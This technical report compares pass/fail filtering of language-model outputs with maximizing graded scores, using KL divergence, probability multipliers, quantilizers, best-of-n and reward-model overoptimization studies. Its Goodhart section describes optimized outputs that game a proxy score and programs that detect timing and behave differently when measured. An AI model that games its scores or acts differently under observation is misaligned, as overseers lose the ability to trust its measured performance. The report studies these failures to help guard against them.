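# Pass/fail verification as bounded selection, compared with maximizing a graded score

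## Generators, verifiers and the ways of choosing among outputs

Selecting with a verifier can produce reliable results from an unreliable generator. The generator proposes outputs, a separate verifier checks them, and only some are kept. Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a program that sorts a large file of customer records. The model chooses its words partly at random, so a hundred requests produce a hundred drafts. Some work, some crash and some sort by the wrong column. The programmer can run every draft against a test suite, a fixed collection of inputs with known answers, and keep only the drafts that get all of them right. She can also time the drafts and prefer the fast ones. Either check will usually get her a better program than a single request would. But the two checks can shift her choice away from the model's ordinary output by very different amounts, which matters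 when a check has flaws.

The model in this example is a generator, the system that proposes outputs. For a given request, it has some probability of writing each possible program, and these probabilities form its base distribution, written a. We can't write out this distribution in full for a language model, but we can sample from it by sending the same request again. The test suite is a pass/fail verifier, which returns 1 (pass) or 0 (fail) for each output. The stopwatch is a graded verifier, which returns a number. A higher number should mean a better output, so the score here is speed, say in records sorted per second. The pass rate, A, is the probability that one draw from the base distribution passes a pass/fail verifier. If one draft in five passes the test suite, A is 0.2.

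The programmer wants a program that works well on files she has not seen yet, and neither check measures that exactly. A draft can pass the suite because someone published the tests and the model memorized the answers, or run fast because it skips half the records.

### Measuring how far selection moves the generator

Any rule for choosing among outputs replaces the base distribution with a new one, b, in which some programs are likelier than before and others less likely. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of new to old probability, with the average taken under the new distribution:

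KL(b‖a) = Σ b(x) ln( b(x) / a(x) )

The sum runs over all outputs x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that 80% of the model's drafts call a ready-made sorting routine, 20% contain their own sorting code, and a selection rule changes the split to 50/50. The ready-made drafts contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8), or about −0.235, and the others contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.458. The divergence is the sum, 0.22 nats. If the rule accepted only drafts with their own sorting code, the first term would be zero and the second would be ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. If only one draft in a million had contained its own sorting code before selection, the same rule would produce a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

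The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite when b gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under a. It also depends on direction. Going from the 50/50 split to 80/20 gives 0.19 nats, slightly less than going from 80/20 to 50/50.

This report uses KL divergence to measure selection pressure, but the measure is crude. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) advised against using it to compare different methods of optimization. A change unrelated to the score still adds to the divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little. For example, a model might write a program that deletes the customer file once in a million drafts. If a selection rule raises this to once in a thousand and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged,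 the dangerous program becomes a thousand times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.006 nats.

It therefore helps to report the probability multiplier, which is the largest factor by which selection raises the probability of any output, alongside the KL divergence. The multiplier is 2.5 in the 50/50 example and 1,000 in the example of the deleted file. It shows when selection has made a rare disaster much more likely, which the KL divergence can hide because it is an average.

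### Four selection rules

Filtering uses a pass/fail verifier. The programmer asks for drafts until one passes the test suite, and takes that one. In the resulting filtered distribution, failing drafts have probability zero and passing drafts keep their relative probabilities, because neither the test suite nor the filtering ranks passing programs. If one passing program was three times as likely as another before filtering, it is still three times as likely afterwards. The filtered distribution's divergence from the base distribution depends only on the pass rate A and equals −ln A, which is 1.61 nats when A is 0.2.

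Best-of-n needs a graded verifier. The programmer draws n drafts, times them all and keeps the fastest. Gao and colleagues give the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the same expression as an upper bound, which is the safer reading, since ties between outputs can bring the true figure lower. At n = 16 this is at most 1.84 nats, and at n = 1,000 at most 5.91. The pressure is finite for any particular n and grows slowly, but the rule sets no limit on n, and a programmer with a larger computing budget can always turn it up. (Some papers, that of Gao and colleagues among them, also call best-of-n "rejection sampling", a name that elsewhere means filtering.)

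A quantilizer also uses a score but doesn't maximize it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in 2015. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives her definition, in which a q-quantilizer returns a random action from the top fraction q of the base distribution, sorted by expected score. With q = 0.01, the programmer works out how fast a draft must be to fall in the fastest 1% of what the model writes, then draws at random from that 1%, where the programs the model is likelier to write are still likelier to be drawn. The value of q corresponds to the pass rate of a filter. Taylor proved that, for any cost that is never negative, the expected cost of quantilizing is at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution.

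Maximizing takes the output with the highest score, however improbable it was. Barring ties, all of the probability goes to one program. If the model would write the top-scoring program once in a billion drafts, choosing it for certain is a divergence of 20.7 nats from the model's own distribution. A rarer program would mean a larger divergence, so no limit is fixed in advance. *when to use quantilization* points out that in a continuous space of actions, the one action a maximizer chooses might have an unlimited loss that the score doesn't reflect. Best-of-n approaches maximizing as n grows, at least among the programs that the model can write.

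### Why a high score can mislead

Economists know the worry about pushing hard on a score as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen. Each has a counterpart in timing programs.

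Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. Measured speed is true speed plus noise, because other jobs on the machine slow some runs more than others, so the draft with the best time was probably lucky as well as fast. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which true value and noise are independent and normally distributed. The share of a measured advantage that is real then equals the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances. If noise varies as much as true speed does, a draft measured at 10% faster than average can be expected to be 5% faster, so the programmer still gains by choosing it, but by less than she measured.

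Causal Goodhart can leave her with no gain. Among ordinary drafts, the fast ones may also be reliable, because careful design produces both speed and reliability. But removing the checks for malformed records makes a draft faster without making it more reliable. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the same mistake with someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the score beyond the range in which it was correlated with the goal. Among competent sorting programs, a faster program has a better algorithm. At speeds far beyond what those programs reach, the only programs left may be ones that do not sort the file. This failure is hard to foresee because weak selection may not reveal it.

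Adversarial Goodhart involves outputs that work against the measurement, such as a program that detects when it is being timed and behaves differently. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a large enough space of programs will contain some that behave this way, and a hard enough search will find them. According to *Embedded Agency*, the four types of Goodhart tend to appear roughly in the order given here as optimization grows stronger, so looking sound under light selection is only weak evidence that a system will be sound under heavy selection.

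Gao and colleagues measured the problem in an experiment with reward models, which are language models trained to score responses by predicting which of two a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges and called its score the gold score. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized outputs for the proxy's score using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. As they optimized harder, the gold score rose at first and later fell. They tested best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

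Noise like that in the normal case above cannot explain the fall, because there a higher measured score always predicts a higher true one. The true-score curve should then rise more slowly than the proxy's but never turn down. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise was of another kind or another form of Goodhart's law was at work. Their setup was synthetic and their models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the exact point where the curve turned down is weak evidence about current systems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the pattern as a reason to test a finished system against held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts, however high its reward-model score.

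### Accepting what is good enough

If the trouble comes from optimizing too hard, an obvious remedy is to stop once the result is good enough. Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organizations make decisions, called this satisficing in 1956. A satisficer takes an option that meets some threshold of acceptability instead of looking for the best one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later suggested designing AI systems this way.

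A threshold alone does not rule out maximizing, though. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% probability of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible. That plan clears the threshold, so a satisficer may adopt it. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work on quantilizers, raises a related objection, that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work because maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

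Both objections arise because satisficing defines which options are acceptable but not which of them the system will pick. Filtering determines the pick by drawing from the base distribution. If the model writes some extreme program once in a billion drafts, and one draft in five passes, then the filter returns that program at most five times in a billion, however easily it passes the tests. The protection comes from the generator's low probability of writing such a program, and the test suite only removes drafts.

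*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains an early version of the same method. Its agent acts in an environment where a few states show a falsely high reward. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks uniformly at random among the states whose observed reward clears a threshold and stays in the one it picked. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's average shortfall from the best true reward gets close to zero when the fraction of corrupt states is small enough. The threshold depends on that fraction. If one state in a hundred is corrupt, the threshold is 0.9, where the maximum reward is 1. A maximizer in the same environment could stay in a corrupt state forever. The random choice is safe only because states with truly high rewards outnumber the corrupt ones, and it would fail most of the time if the corrupt states were more numerous.

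Does requiring only a pass limit how far selection can go wrong, and how much usefulness does it sacrifice? A commenter on *When to use quantilization* raised a question much like the first, asking whether pass/fail grading avoids Goodhart's law. The commenter gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If every extra point brings more money, they all teach to the test, but if they only have to clear a bar, good teachers who care somewhat about real learning can clear it honestly and have no reason to go further. The reply distinguished this from a school picking a teacher at random from those above the bar. In the school's case, the argument needs only that the pool contains a fixed, finite amount of counterfeit performance. Once teachers respond to the bar, nobody has shown that the amount stays finite. A programmer who filters drafts from an unchanging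 model is in the school's position, but training the model on its test results makes it like the teachers who respond to the bar.

The drawback of pass/fail selection is that it doesn't favor the better outputs among those that pass. If the fastest 1% of correct drafts of a program run twice as fast as the rest, a filter that checks only for correctness will return one of them once in a hundred tries on average, so a programmer who wants speed will usually not get it.

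## Working out how much selection a pass/fail verifier applies

A filter's divergence from the base distribution is −ln A, and the proof takes only a few lines. Write v(x) for the verifier's result on an output x, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The pass rate is the total base probability of the passing outputs:

A = Σ a(x) v(x)

Filtering discards the failing outputs, which leaves a total probability of A. Dividing by A brings the total back to 1. The filtered distribution, written f, therefore gives failing outputs a probability of zero and each passing output the probability

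f(x) = a(x) / A

A programmer who requests drafts until one passes draws from exactly this distribution. The probability that she gets a particular passing program x is a(x) on her first request, (1 − A) a(x) on her second, because the first draft must have failed, (1 − A)² a(x) on her third, and so on. These terms add up to a(x)/A. On average she makes 1/A requests.

To find the divergence, put f into the definition of KL divergence. Only passing outputs count, and for every one of them the ratio of new to old probability is 1/A:

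KL(f‖a) = Σ f(x) ln( f(x) / a(x) ) = Σ f(x) ln(1/A) = −ln A

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) proved the result this way in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. They wanted language models to always meet a strict requirement, such as including a certain phrase, without otherwise changing how the models write.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example of a generator with five possible outputs, which have probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three pass, so the pass rate is 0.5 and filtering doubles their probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

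The amount of selection depends only on the pass rate, so a pointless rule that accepts only programs with an even number of lines would apply as much selection as a careful test suite if the same share of drafts passed each. The divergence measures how hard the programmer has selected, but she needs other evidence to know whether she selected for anything useful.

If she adds a second check, she can add its divergence to the first, provided she measures the second pass rate on drafts that passed the first check. Suppose one draft in five passes the test suite and half of those also pass a security scan. The combined pass rate is 0.1, and the total divergence is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30 nats.

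She also needs a separate pass rate for each kind of request. Suppose half of her requests are easy, with a pass rate of 0.5, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 0.001. Pooling all the drafts gives a pass rate of about 0.25, which would mean a divergence of 1.4 nats. The actual divergence is 0.69 nats on the easy requests and 6.91 on the hard ones, for an average of 3.8, so the pooled figure greatly understates the selection on the hard requests.

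### The closest distribution that always passes

Filtering is one way to guarantee a pass. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that wrote the same passing text every time would also meet the requirement. But of all the distributions that always pass, the filtered distribution is the closest to the base.

To see why, let b be any distribution that gives all of its probability to passing outputs. For those outputs, a(x) = A f(x). Substituting this into the divergence gives

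KL(b‖a) = Σ b(x) ln( b(x) / (A f(x)) ) = KL(b‖f) − ln A

KL(b‖f) is never negative, and is zero only when b = f. Every other distribution that always passes therefore has a KL divergence from the base greater than −ln A. Information theorists call f the I-projection of a onto the set of distributions that always pass. The equation is a Pythagorean identity, because the divergences add like the squared sides of a right triangle.

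In the five-output example, a system that always returned the first output would have a divergence of ln(1/0.10), or 2.30 nats. Excluding the failing outputs accounts for 0.69 nats of this, and concentrating on a single passing output accounts for the other 1.61.

If a system's outputs always pass and the base pass rate was 0.2, an auditor can use the identity to conclude that the divergence is at least 1.61 nats. To conclude that it is exactly 1.61, the auditor must also know that the system filters, because a perfect test record is compatible with any amount of selection above the minimum.

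Passing outputs keep their relative probabilities, but the share of true statements can change because a verifier might happen to reject more true statements than false ones.

### Why the probability multiplier matters more

Filtering multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, 1/A, and reduces the probability of every failing output to zero. This puts a limit on harm. Let c(x) be the cost of output x, and suppose that no cost is negative. The expected cost after filtering is

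Σ f(x) c(x) = (1/A) Σ a(x) v(x) c(x) ≤ (1/A) Σ a(x) c(x)

The last sum is the expected cost of an ordinary draw from the generator, so filtering multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/A. Taylor's bound for quantilizers has the same form, with q in place of A.

The bound requires costs that are never negative. Suppose half of the outputs have a cost of 1 and the other half have a cost of −1, meaning a benefit, so the expected cost is zero. A filter that accepted only the first half would raise the expected cost to 1, but with a multiplier of 2, the bound would limit it to twice zero, which is zero. The cost should therefore include only harms, without subtracting benefits.

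In the earlier example, one in a million of the model's drafts is a program that deletes the customer file. If the test suite passes one draft in a hundred, the multiplier is 100, so at most one in 10,000 of the programs the programmer receives will delete the file. This limit holds even in the worst case, where the suite passes every file-deleting draft. If the suite rejects nine in ten of them, the rate falls to one in 100,000.

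The divergence of this filter is 4.6 nats, and that number alone would give far weaker protection. Suppose an auditor knew only that some new distribution was 4.6 nats from the base. How likely could the dangerous program be? The smallest divergence that raises the probability of an event from p to m is

m ln(m/p) + (1 − m) ln( (1 − m)/(1 − p) )

Dymetman derives the formula for the event of passing a verifier, but the same argument works for any event. If p is one in a million, 4.6 nats is enough to raise m to about 38%. The dangerous program would then be about 3,800 times as likely as the filter could make it.

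The table gives the same comparison for other pass rates, always starting from a base probability of one in a million.

| Pass rate | Divergence (nats) | Multiplier | Highest probability under a filter | Highest probability under any distribution with that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 2 in a million | 6.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 5 | 5 in a million | 15% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
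| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |

The gap is so large because KL divergence averages logarithms. Going from one in a million to 38% multiplies the probability by about 380,000, but the natural logarithm of that factor is only 12.9, and it has a weight of 0.38 in the average. A filter multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so it can't boost one of them far more than the others.

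The divergence of any selection rule is at most the logarithm of its multiplier, because an average can't exceed its largest term. A multiplier of 100, for example, means the divergence is at most 4.6 nats. For a filter, the divergence equals the logarithm of the multiplier, so either figure can be calculated from the other. For any other selection rule, it's better to ask for the multiplier, because it can't be calculated from the divergence alone.

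### Limiting the number of attempts

In practice the programmer won't keep requesting drafts forever. Suppose she allows herself k attempts, takes the first draft that passes, and uses the last draft anyway if they all fail. She ends up with a passing program with probability

m = 1 − (1 − A)^k

Each passing program is now m/A times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and each failing program is (1 − m)/(1 − A) times as likely. Averaging the logarithms of these two factors gives the divergence:

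m ln(m/A) + (1 − m) ln( (1 − m)/(1 − A) )

This is the formula for raising the probability of an event, with passing as the event and A as its original probability, so no other method of reaching pass probability m has a lower divergence. The divergence is zero for a single attempt, when m = A. It rises towards −ln A as m approaches 1 but never exceeds it, however many attempts she allows.

The calculation is simpler if she uses no program when every draft fails. Any program she uses then comes from the filtered distribution, and the limit on attempts affects only how often she gets one. The bound on expected cost holds under either policy, because neither makes any program more than 1/A times as likely as before.

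Taking the first pass in k attempts gives the same distribution as best-of-n with n = k, if a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0 and best-of-n breaks ties at random. The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, overstates the divergence here, as the next table shows for a pass rate of 0.2.

| Attempts | Chance of a passing program | Actual divergence (nats) | Usual best-of-n expression |
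|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 99% | 1.53 | 2.05 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1.61 | 3.62 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the usual expression can be too high by any amount. Their counterexample is a generator that works like a fair coin. It has two outputs, each with probability 1/2, and one scores 1 while the other scores 0. Best-of-n returns the worse output only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence is

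ln 2 − h(1/2ⁿ)

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a two-way outcome is. At n = 2 the divergence is 0.13 nats and the usual expression gives 0.19. At n = 10 the figures are 0.69 and 1.40. At n = 1,000 the divergence is still 0.69, just below ln 2, while the usual expression gives 5.91 and continues to grow.

The reason is that once the better output has turned up, further draws can't improve on it. Beirami and colleagues found that the expression is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one. But they assumed that no two outputs have the same score. With a pass/fail verifier, all passing outputs share one score, so the expression fails even if the model never writes the same program twice. An auditor who applied it to a system that tries up to 1,000 drafts against a test suite with a pass rate of 0.2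 would report 5.91 nats instead of the true 1.61. This error is cautious, but it could lead the auditor to reject a system that is within its limit.

### Filtering is different from maximizing a pass/fail reward

A pass/fail verifier gives no credit for doing better than a pass, but that alone does not limit selection. Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and looks for a distribution with the highest average reward. In the five-output example, three different distributions all earn an average reward of 1: filtering, with a divergence of 0.69 nats and a multiplier of 2; always returning the first output, with a divergence of 2.30 nats and a multiplier of 10; and choosing evenly among the three passing outputs, with a divergence of 0.75 nats and a multiplier of 3.3.

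Dymetman describes the reward as flat across all distributions that always pass. There are infinitely many of these, and the reward alone gives no reason to prefer the filtered one. The damage in the example is small only because the rarest passing output had a probability of 0.10 under the generator. A language model can write passing programs that are far rarer, and returning one of those every time would earn the same reward as filtering. So the limit of −ln A comes from drawing at random from the generator's passing outputs, and a maximizer of pass/fail reward has no such limit.

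Adding a penalty for divergence gives the system a reason to prefer the filtered distribution. Suppose it maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base, where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is then proportional to

a(x) exp( v(x)/β )

This raises the probability of every passing output by one factor and lowers that of every failing output by another, just as a limit on attempts does. As β shrinks towards zero, the best distribution approaches the filtered one, because even a tiny penalty breaks ties among distributions that earn the same reward, though the tie returns when β is exactly zero. This is the best solution among all possible distributions, and a real training run may not find it. However, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that some kinds of reinforcement learning lean towards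 the closest passing distribution even without a penalty.

In one online forum discussion, a participant argued that conditioning and maximizing are nearly the same, because conditioning a generator on some property is close to maximizing a score minus a penalty for departing from the generator. Another participant accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. The mathematics shows only that the conditioned distribution is the best distribution by a certain measure, not that a sample drawn from it is the best sample by any measure.

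A third participant proposed a thought experiment in which GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, is used to write a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or part of a word). One method generates five essays and keeps the one that a sentiment classifier rates most positive. The other searches every possible text for the best combination of a positive rating and a high probability under the model. The participant expected the first method to produce a reasonable essay and the second to produce something like the word "good" repeated 600 times. Such a text could well be more probable than any particular sensible essay, but there are so many sensible essays that a random draw will almost always be one of them.

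The algebra shows what the search leaves out. The KL divergence can be split into two parts:

KL(b‖a) = −Σ b(x) ln a(x) + Σ b(x) ln b(x)

The first part penalizes outputs that are improbable under the generator, and a search over individual texts can include it. The second part is smaller when b spreads its probability over many outputs, and it has no counterpart for a single text. Without the second part, the best choice is always one output, or several that tie. In the five-output example, a search for the most probable passing output would return the second output every time, at a divergence of 1.51 nats, while the filter returns it 44% of the time.

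I think the second participant was right, and the distinction matters in practice. A system that searches for the likeliest passing output doesn't have the filter's multiplier of 1/A, even though it may look conservative because it takes the generator's probabilities into account.

### In what sense filtering is satisficing

Sampling until a draft passes closely resembles Simon's satisficing. The programmer considers drafts one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough, because she gains nothing from a draft that passes by a wider margin.

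A satisficer defined only by its threshold may settle on any option that qualifies, as in the paper clip example, so in general its expected cost is guaranteed only to be no higher than the cost of the worst passing program. By contrast, a filter's expected cost is at most 1/A times that of an ordinary draw.

Satisficing can be a form of maximizing. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) studies agents that choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs and aim for performance above a threshold. It shows that these problems are equivalent to standard problems in which the agent maximizes an objective. An agent that maximizes its chance of exceeding the threshold is satisficing with respect to the original score, but it may still search as hard as any other maximizer for the option most likely to pass. The programmer who filters doesn't search this way, because she takes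 the first passing draft the model writes.

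## What changes when a graded score is maximized

A programmer who filters drafts with a test suite can stop at the first draft that passes. If she ranks them by speed, she has no such stopping point because the next draft might be faster, so the amount of selection depends on how many drafts she compares. Maximizing is "unbounded" only in the sense that the task sets no limit on selection. Any real search ends, and with best-of-n, the amount of selection grows slowly as n increases.

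### How quickly the pressure grows

To see how slowly, replace each draft's score with its rank u, the share of the generator's drafts that score lower. If there are no ties, an ordinary draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹, is the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a draft at rank u. It is largest at the very top, where it equals n, so the probability multiplier is at most n. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under the new distribution:

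ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the best of n drafts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the expression remains an upper bound when several outputs share a score.

The table shows what the programmer gains from this if scores are normally distributed. The last two columns give scores in standard deviations above the generator's average.

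| Drafts (n) | Divergence, at most (nats) | Multiplier, at most | Average score of the best draft | Highest average score any method could reach at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

The last column comes from a result that Mroueh proves. If a score's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, no selection method can raise its average by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. For scores that are not normal, the limit uses a constant that describes the tails instead of the standard deviation. Best-of-n comes close to this limit. Beirami and colleagues found that it offers very good trade-offs with n below 1,000. At n = 100, the draft it selects beats an ordinary draft about 99% of the time.

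Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computing and adds only 4.6 nats. The multiplier is less reassuring, because it grows in proportion to n. At n = 10,000, a program that the model writes once in a million drafts could turn up once in a hundred selections.

A full maximizer's divergence is the surprisal of its top-scoring output, −ln a(x), which is very large for a long text. A 500-token program in which every token had a probability of 0.6 would have a surprisal of 255 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10¹¹¹ drafts to reach that divergence.

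An auditor should not treat a single improbable text as evidence of optimization, because every long draft has a large surprisal, including drafts that nobody selected. The maximizer's divergence is large because it would return that one text on every request.

A direct search for a high score can find texts that are far more improbable than ordinary drafts. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched token by token for texts that the reward model Starling 7B would score highly. The best text they found was 133 tokens long and had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats under the language model Llama 2-chat, or about 10 nats per token, so nobody would ever get it by sampling.

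### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n is a compromise between an ordinary draw and best-of-n. The programmer draws n drafts as before, then picks one of them at random, giving each a weight of

exp( s × score )

The number s sets how strongly she favors high scores. At s = 0 the result is an ordinary draw from the generator, and as s grows the procedure approaches best-of-n. As n grows with s held fixed, the distribution of the result approaches one proportional to a(x) exp(s × score). This distribution solves the penalized problem in the previous section, with a grade in place of a pass and s in place of 1/β.

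Soft best-of-n also has a bound if the score always lies between 0 and some maximum R. No draft's weight can be more than exp(sR) times another's, so no output becomes more than exp(sR) times as likely as before, however many drafts the programmer draws. With scores between 0 and 1 and s = 3, the multiplier is at most about 20 and the divergence at most 3 nats. The programmer has to set this bound herself by fixing both s and the range of the score. Records sorted per second has no natural maximum, so she would have to cap it.

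*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reports, from theory and experiments, that softening the choice, so that the top-scoring draft isn't always picked, reduces the harm from overoptimization, especially when the score is a poor guide to quality. This makes sense, since an unreliable score gives little reason to prefer the top draft to the one just below it.

### How the true score rises and falls

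Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall of the true score in their 2022 experiments. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let u and w be positive constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-n, the gain in true score was close to

d (u − w d)

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

d (u − w ln d)

with different constants. The first term in each is the benefit of selecting, and the second is the damage from selecting on a flawed proxy. The score that the proxy itself gave went on rising, roughly in proportion to d.

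For best-of-n, the formula peaks at d = u/(2w) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Suppose the peak came at 3 nats, or about 54 drafts. The gain would fall to zero at 12 nats, but the programmer would need about 440,000 drafts to reach that point. A team with a modest computing budget could stay near the peak without trying to, and might conclude that its reward model was sound.

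Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted well. However, the 12 nats in this example are beyond the range they tested.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A penalty on divergence, the standard safeguard, did not measurably raise the true score reached at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. They attributed the decline in true score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to favor length, and selection can then favor answers that are much longer than is useful.

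With fewer than about 2,000 human-style comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. They could not find a clean rule for how much additional data helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain from selection is then at most

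σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. The reasoning is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data reveal nothing about any others. Selection can do no better than find the best of the relevant responses among those 2M.

If M is 300,000 and p is 1%, the second term is 8.7 nats, and allowing more divergence than that can't raise the limit on the gain. With ten times as many comparisons, the term would be only 11 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of roughly ln n, so the number of drafts worth drawing grows at most in proportion to the amount of relevant data. The exact stopping point is less certain, because the gain from the best procedure that Aouad and colleagues could construct has a term closer to ln(p√(2M)), which is about half as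 many nats when p is close to 1.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the best true score over values of n up to 8,192. That peak grew in line with the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, against 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. Plain ln M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (0.990), so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the square root specifically. The pattern also held when label noise reversed a third of the comparisons. As in 2022, however, they used a model in place of human judges.

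Other theoretical work examines whether best-of-n is a bad method or people just use it with too large an n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected response beats an ordinary one. Suppose the proxy misjudges a fraction ε of comparisons between two ordinary responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the proxy misjudges at most nε of the comparisons between a selected response and an ordinary one. If ε is 0.1%, this bound is 10% at n = 100, but it reaches 100% at n = 1,000 and so guarantees nothing.

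Sriraman and Block prove that, when methods are judged by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best that any method can guarantee from samples and proxy scores alone. Huang and colleagues had earlier found it suboptimal when methods are judged by average true score. Neither result justifies increasing n indefinitely, and choosing n well requires some knowledge of how often the proxy is wrong.

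### When rare errors dominate the score

How bad the result of selection can be depends on the largest errors in the score. The measured score is the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Very large errors are then rare but still frequent enough to matter, whereas under a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, they almost never happen.

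Kwa and colleagues proved that a penalty or limit on KL divergence gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose that one draft in a million triggers a fault in the timer and gets a score of a million. Raising the frequency of such drafts to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average score and only 0.006 nats to the divergence, the same as in the earlier example of the file-deleting program. With heavy tails there is always a rarer and larger error, so the average score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, even if the true value doesn't improve.

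They also studied a pass mark, where the system draws at random from the outputs whose measured score is above some threshold. An output can clear a high mark because it is very good or because the error in its score is very large. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, almost every output that clears a very high mark does so because of error, and its true value is that of an ordinary draw. As the mark rises, the average true value of the accepted outputs therefore returns to the generator's average.

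As a simplified example, suppose that drafts' true speeds are normally distributed and that the timer is exact except for one fault. The fault affects one draft in 10,000, regardless of its true speed, and makes it look faster than any correctly timed program.

| Pass mark | Multiplier | Faulty readings among accepted drafts | Average true speed (standard deviations above the generator's average) |
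|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 1% | 2.64 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 3.06 |
| Top 0.02% | 5,000 | 50% | 1.98 |
| Top 0.01% | 10,000 | 100% | 0 |

In every row, the frequency of faulty readings equals the multiplier times one in 10,000, which is the most that the filter bound permits. But a threshold protects against faulty readings only if the pass rate stays well above the frequency of large errors. With a high enough pass mark, a filter fails in the same way as a maximizer. Best-of-n does no better here, since with 10,000 drafts it would pick a faulty reading 63% of the time.

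The opposite happens if the tail of the error is light enough. Kwa and colleagues proved that raising the mark increases the average true value without limit when the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. They acknowledge that the independence assumption seems to be false in practice.

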